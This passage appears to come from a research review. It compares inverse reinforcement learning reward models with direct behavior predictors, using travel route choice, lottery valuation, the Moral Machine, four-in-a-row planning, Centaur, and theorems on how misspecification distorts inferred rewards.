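The forecast also depends on congestion. If the drivers who avoid the toll slow the other road by 3 minutes, the predicted share on the fast road in the second row rises from 31% to 45%. Tran and colleagues therefore call for recalculating congestion along with each traveler's choices when forecasting the effects of tolls and closures. A reward model that leaves out this effect can fail even when its weights are right.

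They also list reasons other than price sensitivity why a traveler might seem to avoid a tolled road. The traveler may have to drop off a child at school first, may not know the alternatives, or may have no car. The GPS record may also have a gap. A flexible reward can fit the effects of all of these, so it would match the recorded trips well but give a poor forecast for the next toll, because a school run or a GPS gap has nothing to do with the price.

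### The missing before-and-after evidence

A direct test would be to fit both kinds of model to trips made before a real toll, closure or new road, and score them on trips made afterward. Tran and colleagues propose this design and stress that researchers must not refit the models in between. They recommend comparing the models on the likelihood they assign to the new trips and on how closely their predicted changes in traffic match the actual changes.

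Their review finds limited evidence about transfer between networks and responses to actual interventions. They note that Zhao and Liang's success with new destinations doesn't prove that the reward would stay the same in another city or under another policy, and that Song and colleagues' transfer tests provide little evidence about real transport policies. The review doesn't claim to cover every study, so someone may have compared the models under an actual intervention, but it shows that the case for inferred rewards doesn't yet rest on this kind of evidence.

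A fair test would give both models the same information about the change. It would help to run the test twice, once with travel times forecast in advance and once with travel times measured after the change. A model that predicts well only with the measured times has described drivers' choices correctly but received a bad traffic forecast. The timing of the test trips also matters, because a driver who takes the closed road on the first morning may not have heard about the closure.

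### New groups of people and risky choices

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer between groups of people much more systematically than the trajectory studies do, but for single choices rather than trajectories. Participants in economic experiments saw a lottery, such as a 50% chance of winning $10, and stated the guaranteed amount they considered equally good. The data come from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, averaging about 2,750 answers per group.

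Two economic models serve as the reward models. Expected utility theory describes each person's attitude to risk with one parameter. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters and also allows for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities. Two flexible predictors, a random forest and kernel regression, serve as the direct behavior models. The random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression bases each prediction mainly on similar lotteries.

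Andrews and colleagues fit a model to one group, the training domain, and test it on another, the target domain. They define three measures:

- Transfer error is the model's average error in the target domain.
- Normalized transfer error divides this by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the target domain itself.
- Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the same model's error when fitted to the target domain.

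For example, suppose a model fitted to one group has an error of $6 when it predicts a new group. Refitting it to the new group would reduce the error to $4, and the best refitted model would have an error of $3. The normalized transfer error is 6/3 = 2, and the transfer deterioration is 6/4 = 1.5. The first ratio helps to choose between models, and the second shows how much collecting new data and refitting would help.

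Within a group, the flexible predictors were slightly better. Each had a lower held-out error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% higher.

The ranking of the models changed when they were trained on one group and tested on another. The table shows the 5th and 95th percentiles of the normalized transfer error over all pairs of training and target groups.

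| Model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Prospect theory and the forest both transferred almost perfectly in favorable cases, but the forest did far worse in unfavorable ones. When Andrews and colleagues compared the two models pair by pair, the forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

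A further test suggests that the flexible predictors had trouble mainly because the lotteries were new, rather than because they had overfit to the quirks of a group. Thirty of the groups come from a study that used almost the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries. Among these groups, where the people differed but the lotteries barely did, the economic models and the flexible predictors had indistinguishable ranges of transfer error.

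Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose the training group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory and a simple decision tree can both fit this answer exactly. If a new group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Suppose instead that the new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11. The tree was trained on only one answer, so it predicts $3 again.

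This suggests that a new population is difficult for both kinds of model. If drivers in another city care less about time, for example, a reward inferred in the first city will be wrong too. It also suggests that the structure of a reward model is most useful when people face unfamiliar situations, such as a toll.

The comparison is limited evidence about trajectories. Each person makes one decision at a time, so there is no planner and errors can't compound. The score is based on the squared error of a stated dollar amount, so it doesn't measure how well the models predict the probabilities of different answers. The two flexible predictors are also particularly bad at extrapolating. A forest can't predict a value higher than any in its training data, while a neural network with suitable inputs might do better.

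Reward models can try to account for differences between people. Liang and colleagues include traits such as age, gender and income as inputs to their reward for daily activities in Singapore. Such a model can predict a new population's behavior only if the relation between these traits and the reward stays the same, which is more plausible than everyone having the same reward. However, a cloned policy could also use these traits.

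*Context-aware inverse reinforcement learning for modeling individuals’ daily activity schedules*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, reports that IRL generalized better than a discrete choice model and several imitation methods. According to Tran and colleagues, the test used held-out contexts from one large travel survey in which each person reported a single day. The result is encouraging for IRL, but such a test doesn't show how people would behave if their circumstances changed.

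### When varied data lets direct models transfer

A direct behavior model has trouble with new situations because nothing in its training data resembles them, and more varied data can remove this problem. If the training data include hundreds of tolls on different roads, at different prices and in many cities, predicting the effect of one more toll is close to ordinary held-out prediction. A network that receives prices, travel times and shortest-path distances could learn how drivers respond directly from the data. It could also learn patterns that a standard planner rules out, such as drivers who ignore a toll until the first bill arrives.

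Several results suggest that part of the reward model's advantage disappears when the training data cover more situations, though none involves a real change to a road network. Zhao and Liang found that cloning caught up with the reward model on unseen destinations when trained on 10,000 trips. When Andrews and colleagues trained on three groups instead of one, the economic models' advantage shrank. In Villin and colleagues' simulations, an imitation method that never replanned did almost as well as IRL after training on several evenly varied environments.

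Refitting also reduces the need for transfer. Andrews and colleagues found that flexible predictors gained the most from refitting to the new domain. A navigation company may receive thousands of trips within a day of a road closure, so it could soon update a cloned policy. A city deciding whether to build a road needs its forecast years before there are any trips on that road to refit to.

Whether a dataset is large enough depends on the change being tested. Tran and colleagues recommend measuring data in independent units, such as travelers, cities or interventions. Ten million trips in a city without tolls provide no direct evidence about tolls, however well they show drivers' ordinary routes. Major closures and new tolls are rare, so even a very large trip dataset may contain few independent examples of them.

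Even with varied data, a model can mistake a correlation for a cause. Cities often put tolls on their fastest roads, so a direct model might learn that tolls attract drivers. A reward model fitted to the same trips can make the same mistake, but the analyst can require its weight on monetary cost to be negative, or take the value of time from other research. Building such knowledge into a direct model is harder, though an analyst could restrict the network so that raising a road's toll never makes drivers more likely to choose it.

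With enough interventions, researchers could measure how reliable either kind of forecast is. Andrews and colleagues note that their method also works with pairs of datasets, one from before a change and one from after. Each pair would count as one domain, and the errors on past pairs would give a range for the error on the next. Their example of the predictions economists make before such changes is Daniel McFadden's 1974 forecast of demand for BART, then a new rail system in the San Francisco Bay Area. The method assumes that the next intervention resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is easier to defend for a tenth toll road than for a city's first rail line.

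## Laboratory experiments that use a flexible predictor as a yardstick

Like Andrews and colleagues, other economists and psychologists compare theories with flexible predictors, in this case to find out how much a theory misses. They train a flexible predictor on a very large set of human choices and use its score on held-out choices to estimate how predictable those choices are. If an interpretable model scores much worse, it has missed some regularity in behavior. If the two score about the same, the remaining errors are probably noise or depend on something that neither model receives as input.

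The flexible predictor in these studies is a direct behavior model, and the interpretable model usually explains choices by values, preferences or planning. The researchers use the flexible model to find faults in the interpretable one, which they want to keep.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, turn this comparison into a number. A model's completeness is the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

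completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule that any sensible model should beat. A 2019 version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, gives an example in which 179 students in Zurich stated how much each of 50 lotteries was worth to them. The naive rule predicts that students value each lottery at its average payout. To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that predicts the average answer other students gave for the same lottery.

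| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 0.95. Students gave different answers to the same lottery, so no predictor that knows only the lottery could have an error much below 67.38. To reduce the error much further, researchers would need new inputs, such as each student's answers to other lotteries.

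Completeness varies a lot between problems. When people tried to write down random-looking sequences of coin flips, the best model of their mistakes was only 24% complete. Completeness also depends on which cases the researchers include. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 67% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another set, in which one action was clearly better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random.

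A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore measure how well a model fits made-up data in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* They draw random answers that satisfy a few basic conditions and fit the model to them. The model's restrictiveness is its average error on these answers divided by the baseline's. A value of 0 means the model fits every made-up dataset perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than the baseline.

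For lotteries, the conditions are that each answer lies between the two prizes and that a better lottery gets a higher answer. Prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28, so it would have fit many other patterns of answers fairly well. This makes its 95% completeness less impressive. A rival theory, in which people especially dislike outcomes that disappoint them, has a restrictiveness of 0.47 but is only 27% complete, because the patterns it rules out include the one that people follow.

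For a single destination, a reward model with a separate reward for every state and action has a restrictiveness of 0 by this measure, because the log-policy reward reproduces any policy. So the model could have perfect completeness even if people never planned.

Both measures use the best-fitting version of a model. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes scoring all the predictions a theory allows, so that a theory scores lower if many of its parameter settings fit badly.

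### Separating a model's errors from noise

Completeness shows how much a model misses but not what it misses. The usual way to find out is to look at the cases where the model's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that in large datasets many of these cases are noise. Let f be the true average response, g the model's prediction, and y an observed response with noise of variance σ². Then

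E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error. If researchers replace y with the prediction f̂ of a neural network trained on all the data, the noise term becomes

2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

This depends on the network's own error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. Once that error is smaller than σ², the network is a better guide to the model's mistakes than the data are.

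Suppose 70% of people would make a certain choice, the model predicts 65%, and 20 people faced that choice. The observed share has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it could easily be 60% or 80%. A network trained on thousands of similar choices might predict 69%, which is much closer to the true 70%.

Agrawal and colleagues call their method scientific regret minimization, because it penalizes a model only for errors it could have avoided. They applied it to about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should spare when it must hit one. Their interpretable model adds up a value for each person or animal in a group and subtracts penalties if the group is crossing illegally or if the car must swerve to spare it. The model then applies the standard formula for noisily rational choice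 to these totals. It is a reward model for a single decision, with 22 parameters.

This model's prediction was furthest from the raw data in a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 very similar dilemmas, the share was between 11% and 26%. Chance can't produce such a difference with 649 people, so the record is probably faulty. A researcher who started with the largest errors on the raw data would have tried to explain this result first.

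The model's largest disagreements with the network were more informative. In many of these cases, the car could spare a human who was crossing illegally only by swerving into an animal. The model's penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the human's higher value, so it often predicted that people would save the animal. Most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favors humans over animals whatever the circumstances, and a similar rule that favors the young over the old. In later rounds, they added exceptions and interactions between rules.

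After four rounds, the model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Three of the new patterns also held up in preregistered experiments with new participants:

- People protected criminals less than other humans when the alternative was a dog.
- They were more lenient toward children crossing illegally on their own than toward children crossing with an adult.
- When there was no crossing signal, they gave the benefit of the doubt only to the pedestrians they valued more.

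One of the four effects predicted for children wasn't statistically significant, but most of the other results were as expected. This is good evidence that the network had captured real features of moral judgment, since a quirk of the original dataset would be unlikely to reappear in a new experiment.

### A planner for four-in-a-row

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, apply this method to sequences of moves in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a line wins. The data come from a mobile app and cover 10.9 million games by 1.2 million people, who always moved first against a computer opponent. They trained their models on 90% of the games, tested them on 5%, and used the remaining 5% to tune the networks.

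Their interpretable model is a planner refined in earlier studies. It rates a position by adding up weighted features, such as how many unfinished lines each player has and how close the pieces are to the center. It then searches ahead along the most promising line of play. For example, if it rates one move at 2.3 and another at 1.8, it first examines the opponent's replies to the 2.3 move. If one reply would lower that rating to 0.3, the planner explores the other move next. To reduce computation, it drops moves with low initial ratings. To imitate human error, it adds random noise to its ratings and ignores some features at random on each move.

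Of the laboratory studies, this one comes closest to testing planning with an inferred reward, because Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted the feature weights to people's moves. However, the weights describe how promising a position looks to a player, and every player's goal is still to win.

The planner can simulate moves, but no formula gives their probabilities. The researchers therefore estimated the log-probability of each move a person made by running the planner repeatedly until it made the same move. The more attempts this took, the lower the estimate.

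As a yardstick, they trained 25 neural networks of increasing size to predict the next move from the current board, and stopped when larger networks no longer improved the likelihood. The largest network also reproduced general habits of play almost exactly, such as starting near the center and gradually moving outward.

| Model | NLL per move | Top move correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.17 | 34.9% |
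| Largest network | 1.87 | 41.7% |

The network's NLL is 0.30 lower per move than the planner's. People made about 7.6 moves per game, so the network assigns roughly ten times as much probability as the planner to a typical player's moves over a whole game. Choosing at random among the empty squares would have an NLL of about 3.3 per move, which makes the planner about 79% complete.

The planner and the network receive the same input, the current board, so a record of earlier moves can't explain the gap. But the positions of a player's earlier pieces may reveal something about the player. For example, when people started away from the center, they tended to keep playing near their existing pieces. The network predicted this, while the planner predicted that they would return to the center. The planner also used one set of weights for all 1.2 million people, although earlier studies found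 that the best weights differ from person to person. A network can partly adjust to such differences when the position looks like a beginner's.

### Using the disagreements to improve the planner

The planner's top choice differed from the person's move in about 2.7 million test positions. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, so a lookup table would be useless, and a single unexpected move is weak evidence that the planner is wrong. Many of the planner's worst predictions were for moves that the network also failed to predict, such as when the person overlooked an immediate win.

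Kuperwajs and colleagues instead sorted positions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's and the planner's move probabilities. They inspected the positions with the largest divergence by hand, grouped similar ones, and made three cumulative changes to the planner.

The first change added a bias toward opening in a corner. People often do this, especially in the upper left, although it has no strategic purpose. The change improved the likelihood very little.

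The second change fixed a mistake in the planner's search. When an opponent was about to win, the planner often played an attractive attacking move elsewhere instead of blocking, which people rarely did. The blocking move created no new lines for the player, so the planner rated it poorly and dropped it before searching far enough ahead to reach the loss. Kuperwajs and colleagues added a feature for immediate threats, which kept blocking moves in the search. This version's NLL was 0.031 lower than the original planner's.

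The third change gave value to lines that look promising but have no room to reach four. It corrected the predictions for the positions that had inspired it but made other predictions worse, and the overall likelihood fell slightly. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that people value such lines.

The best version therefore closed about a tenth of the gap, raising completeness from about 79% to 81%. Agrawal and colleagues closed nearly all of their gap, but their task was easier because each moral dilemma was a single choice and a new rule changed the predictions directly. In four-in-a-row, a new feature also changes which moves the planner explores, so a correction for one kind of position can cause errors in another.

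The planner is still useful even though the network has a better likelihood. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* uses the same kind of planner to study people with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Unlike the network, the planner has separate components for judging positions and for looking ahead, so researchers can ask which of them the damage affects.

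### Centaur, one predictor for many experiments

Training a new network for each experiment requires far more data than most laboratories can collect. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, instead trained a single predictor, Centaur, on data from 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions and every choice, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices from about 60,000 participants.

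Centaur is a sequence model, since its input includes everything the participant has done so far. Binz and colleagues compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models designed for particular tasks. The table shows the NLL per response, first for participants left out of training and then for two experiments that weren't in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
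|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options with unknown payoffs | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Centaur predicted new participants better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments compared. Part of its advantage may come from adapting to each person. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur, like the transformer that predicted Overcooked players, can learn a participant's habits from earlier choices.

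In the last row, the cognitive model used parameters fitted to a similar two-option task and did only slightly better than guessing, which would score ln 3 = 1.10. Centaur had trained on many kinds of experiment, including other tasks with unknown payoffs, so its lead fits the earlier evidence that varied data helps direct models transfer.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur for scientific regret minimization. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a model and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines the likelihood with a penalty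 for extra parameters. The rule's AIC was 181.7 and Centaur's was 72.5, where lower is better.

In the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and trusting the best expert. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is easy to understand. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network from scratch. But Centaur had trained on other participants in the same experiment, so the example doesn't show that it would be as useful for a new experiment.

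### Objections to Centaur

One objection is that Centaur relies on patterns in people's choices that have little to do with the task. If someone tends to repeat their last choice, for example, a model can predict the next one without knowing what the person is choosing between. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when researchers removed the task description. In other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when researchers removed the earlier choices.

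This is a serious problem for the claim that Centaur captures how people respond to a task, but less so for its use as a yardstick. People do tend to repeat choices, and a cognitive model that leaves this out is incomplete. The objection does affect how to interpret the gap, because the cognitive model may be missing a simple habit that has nothing to do with how people learn or plan.

A stricter test lets Centaur complete an experiment by itself, with no human choices to copy. Binz and colleagues did this with a task in which people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown payoffs. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. However, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur doesn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. In some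 simulations of another task, Centaur never adapted after the better option changed without warning. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur did. These conflicting results make it unwise to rely on Centaur's likelihood alone, especially for unfamiliar tasks.

Other critics object that prediction isn't explanation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that similar behavior shows similar mental processes. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) describes Centaur as completing stories about people in experiments rather than taking part in them, but accepts that such a model may become a very good predictor. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur lacks the limits of a human mind, but praises Psych-101 as a resource.

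*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that the underlying network could just as well learn to imitate behavior that no human would show. In the terms used above, its restrictiveness is close to 0. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This shows that the trained model is specific to humans, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same network might have predicted the artificial agent well if it had been trained on that agent.

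A low NLL doesn't make Centaur a theory of the mind, as its critics rightly point out. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn it into one. Scientific regret minimization doesn't need the predictor to be a theory, because the explanation comes from the model that researchers build with its help.

### How the yardstick moves

The lowest achievable error depends on the inputs. In four-in-a-row, the networks weren't given the player's identity or how long the player had thought about the move. Adding this information would probably improve their predictions, as adding earlier moves did in chess, and some of what now counts as noise would become predictable.

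Completeness also depends on the amount of data. With small samples of the Moral Machine data, the choice models predicted better than the network, so their completeness relative to the network would have been above 100%. As the sample grew, the network overtook them. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists several laboratory settings where economic models predict nearly as well as the best flexible predictor, including average cooperation in repeated games and choices between lotteries. She notes that more data could still put the flexible predictors ahead, and suggests varying the sample size to see whether they are still improving.

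A better network can also lower a model's completeness without any change to the model. Kuperwajs and colleagues showed that enlarging their network wouldn't help much, but a different design might. If a later network reached an NLL of 1.77, the original planner's completeness would fall from 79% to 74%. The gap between a flexible predictor and an interpretable model is therefore a minimum estimate of what the interpretable model misses, as long as the predictor hasn't overfitted and the test set is large.

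## What losing to a direct model says about the inferred reward

When a direct behavior model predicts people better than a reward model does, it is tempting to conclude that the inferred reward is wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. The direct model has a higher held-out log-likelihood, so something in the reward model is false.
2. The false part is the reward.
3. A false reward gives wrong answers to the questions it was meant to answer.

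The first step is sound if the comparison is fair. The second usually needs more evidence, and the third depends on the question.

### What a loss can establish

The first step requires that both models have the same inputs and fit well, and that the gap between them is too large to be due to chance. The analyst also has to rule out overfitting. If a flexible reward model matches the direct model on the training trips and loses only on new ones, it may have too many parameters for its data rather than wrong assumptions about people.

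If the comparison is fair, losing to a direct model shows that no reward the analyst allowed, combined with the chosen planner, reproduces what people do. It can't show that people have no reward, because a flexible enough reward can reproduce any policy. The reward also may not be the cause of the loss, since the likelihood also depends on the features, the state, the planner, the list of available actions and the pooling of data from different people.

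### Tests for six possible causes

An analyst can find the cause by changing one part of the comparison at a time, refitting, and measuring how much the gap on held-out trips shrinks.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Give the feature to both models | The reward model improves more than the direct model |
| Missing history | Remove earlier steps from the direct model's inputs | The direct model loses most of its lead |
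| Wrong planner or noise | Keep the reward, ideally a known one, and swap the planner | Predictions improve with the same reward |
| Different people pooled | Give each person or group separate weights | Predictions of the same people's later trips improve |
| Unrecorded constraints | Find out which actions each person could take, and delete the rest | Predictions improve, and the weights change |
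| Poor optimization | Restart the search, and fit data simulated from the model | Restarts reach different likelihoods, or the fit misses the known weights |

Even a feature missing from both models can make the reward model predict worse than the direct model, because the direct model may infer the feature from something else, such as location. In the off-road driving study by Zhang and colleagues, a reward model predicted worse than behavior cloning without recent motion and better with it.

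Results on the effect of history are harder to interpret. If earlier steps still help predict the next action once the current state is known, Tran and colleagues treat that as evidence against a memoryless model, but not conclusive evidence. Earlier steps might help only because they reveal the destination or the driver's identity. Repeating the test with the destination and driver included would separate these explanations.

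In the cleanest test of the planner so far, Laidlaw and Dragan kept the objective of the game Overcooked and changed only the model of human error. Predictions improved from no better than chance to nearly as good as those of behavior cloning. The test is weaker when the reward is inferred, because refitting the reward weights can partly make up for a wrong planner.

Ignoring constraints can reverse the sign of an inferred reward. Suppose 40% of drivers have no toll tag and can't use a toll road, and 60% of the others choose it. Overall, 36% of drivers take the road. A model that treats the road as open to everyone infers log-odds of −0.58, as if drivers disliked it. Among drivers who can use the road, the log-odds are +0.41. If the city gave everyone a tag, the model would badly underestimate the traffic. Choices alone don't show whether drivers dislike a road or can't use it, so Tran and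 colleagues suggest using surveys, regulations and vehicle records.

When the reward is linear, a simple check for poor optimization is to compare the model's expected feature counts with the observed counts on the training trips. If they differ, the search stopped too early.

Several causes can operate together, and a change meant to test one of them can close the gap for another reason. For example, separate weights for each driver may fit a habit unrelated to the features. A completely flexible reward can close the gap whatever the cause, so it can't show which cause is responsible.

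### The reward that a wrong model converges to

Let π* be the policy people follow and π_θ the reward model's policy with weights θ. As the number of trips grows, the model's average log-likelihood per step approaches the average of ln π_θ(a | s) over the situations and actions in people's trips. Subtracting this from the same average for π*, the best achievable value, gives

shortfall(θ) = average over visited states of KL(π*(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s))

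Only π_θ depends on the weights, so maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing this shortfall. If the model is correct, the shortfall is zero at the true weights. If the model is misspecified, the fit converges to the reward whose predictions are nearest in KL divergence to people's behavior in the states they visit. The remaining shortfall is the likelihood gap between the fitted reward model and a perfect direct model with the same inputs.

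The estimate therefore depends on where the data come from. A back road that 1% of drivers use barely affects the fit, even if a closure would later send everyone there. More trips of the same kind make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to people's preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar limit for rewards learned from comparisons, where extra comparisons reduce the statistical error but not the bias caused by a fixed error in the assumed beliefs.

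### A wrong weight with no loss of likelihood

Suppose drivers choose between two routes, and the log-odds of taking the faster one are 0.2 per minute saved plus 0.5 per turn avoided. An analyst fits a reward model that leaves out turns. In one city, each minute saved always comes with 0.4 turns avoided, so the fitted weight on time is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 per minute. The model's probabilities are exactly right in that city, so no direct model can predict better there.

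The table applies this weight in three cities, always with a route that saves 5 minutes.

| City | Turns on the faster route | Drivers who take it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the analyst fitted the model | 2 fewer | 88% | 88% |
| Second city | the same | 73% | 88% |
| Third city | 2 more | 50% | 88% |

Held-out trips from the first city can't reveal the error, no matter how many there are. The weight can also lead to wrong predictions within that city. If each dollar of toll lowers the log-odds by 0.8, drivers value an hour at $15, but the model implies that they value it at $30. It would therefore overestimate how many drivers would pay for a new toll lane that saves time without reducing the number of turns.

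Now suppose the analyst pools equal numbers of these choices from the first two cities. The fitted weight becomes 0.28. If 90% of the choices come from the first city, it becomes 0.37, even though drivers' preferences are the same. In the equal mix, the model now loses to a direct model that also receives the number of turns, but only by about 0.02 per choice. So the weight can be wrong by 40% even when the gap is small.

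### A large loss that leaves the trade-off intact

The opposite can happen when drivers have habits. Suppose drivers respond to minutes and turns as before, but each also has a habitual route, and habit adds 2 to the log-odds of taking it. Half the drivers habitually take each route, and their habits are unrelated to minutes and turns.

When the routes are otherwise equal, a driver takes the habitual one 88% of the time. With enough of the driver's earlier trips, a sequence model reaches a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 0.37 per choice. A reward model that omits the habit gives the habitual route a 50% chance and has an NLL of 0.69. The gap is 0.33 per choice, so over ten choices the sequence model assigns more than 25 times as much probability to the driver's actual choices.

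The reward model still recovers how drivers trade minutes against turns. When the differences between routes are small, ignoring the habit multiplies both weights by about 0.42, lowering them to 0.084 per minute and 0.21 per turn, so avoiding a turn is still worth 2.5 minutes. The weights shrink by the same factor because minutes and turns affect choices only through their combined log-odds, and the habit weakens that combined effect.

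Omitting habit does make the model's forecasts of large changes less accurate. If one route became 20 minutes faster, 94% of drivers would take it, but the model predicts 84%. Real habits are also likely to be related to the features, because people probably form them on routes that were once faster. If those routes still tend to be faster, omitting habit will inflate the weight on time.

The size of a likelihood gap is therefore a poor measure of the error in a reward. Leaving out turns doubled a weight without lowering the likelihood, whereas omitting a strong habit lowered the likelihood a lot but preserved the ratio an economist would want.

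### Planner and reward cannot be separated from behavior alone

Changing the planner can improve predictions, but it can't prove that the reward is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) writes a person's policy as π = p(R), where R is the reward and the planner p contains all the person's biases. It proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is trivial because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

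A driver who always takes the fastest route might like speed and plan well, hate speed and always choose the option they like least, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule. All three descriptions predict the same trips. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so even a flawless direct model wouldn't help distinguish between them. Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, although it can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping.

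Armstrong and Mindermann give reason to doubt that simplicity alone could pick out the right reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that the fixed-rule explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little beyond the policy itself, while a realistic account of human biases needs more. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language.

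In practice, IRL researchers assume a planner, which rules out the driver who always chooses the worst option. This assumption is sensible, but it doesn't come from the data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says a method must either assume how people turn rewards into behavior or learn it from data. Learning it requires additional information, such as tasks where researchers already know the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases and rewards in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

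### How far a small modeling error can distort the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct planner doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the reward can be any function. Then for every planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward, including the maximum-entropy planner, an arbitrarily small error in the policy can put the inferred reward at a distance arbitrarily close to 1 from the true reward.

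If one driver takes the highway 50.1% of the time and another takes it 49.9% of the time, both are almost indifferent, but their preferences are opposite. The distance ignores how weak those preferences are, so confusing the two drivers counts as the largest possible error. The same 0.2-percentage-point error wouldn't reverse the inferred preference of a driver who takes the highway 80% of the time.

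Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which they consider very large. This is because a shaping term that has no effect at a discount factor of 0.95 has an effect at 0.96 equal to 0.01 times the potential, and the potential can be arbitrarily large. They prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities. A wrong assumption about the overall amount of randomness is harmless by their measure, because it only rescales the reward.

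These theorems describe worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the reward may avoid some of them, and a route model with 22 road features can't represent most shaping terms. The theorems show that a nearly correct planner doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, but they don't establish how large the error is in a typical route model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too construct a case where a tiny modeling error ruins the reward, but it requires a person whose behavior is unusual at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under an extra condition, they prove that

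expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average over visited states of KL(π* ‖ π_θ*)

Here π_θ* is the assumed model's policy with the true weights. The condition is that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the weights, curves downward by at least c everywhere. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave this condition mostly unexamined and assume that only one reward fits best.

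The bound also doesn't guarantee that a small likelihood gap means a small error, because it uses the divergence at the true weights, while the gap depends on the fitted ones. In the city where the analyst omitted turns, the gap is zero, but the divergence at the true weight on time is 0.067 per choice.

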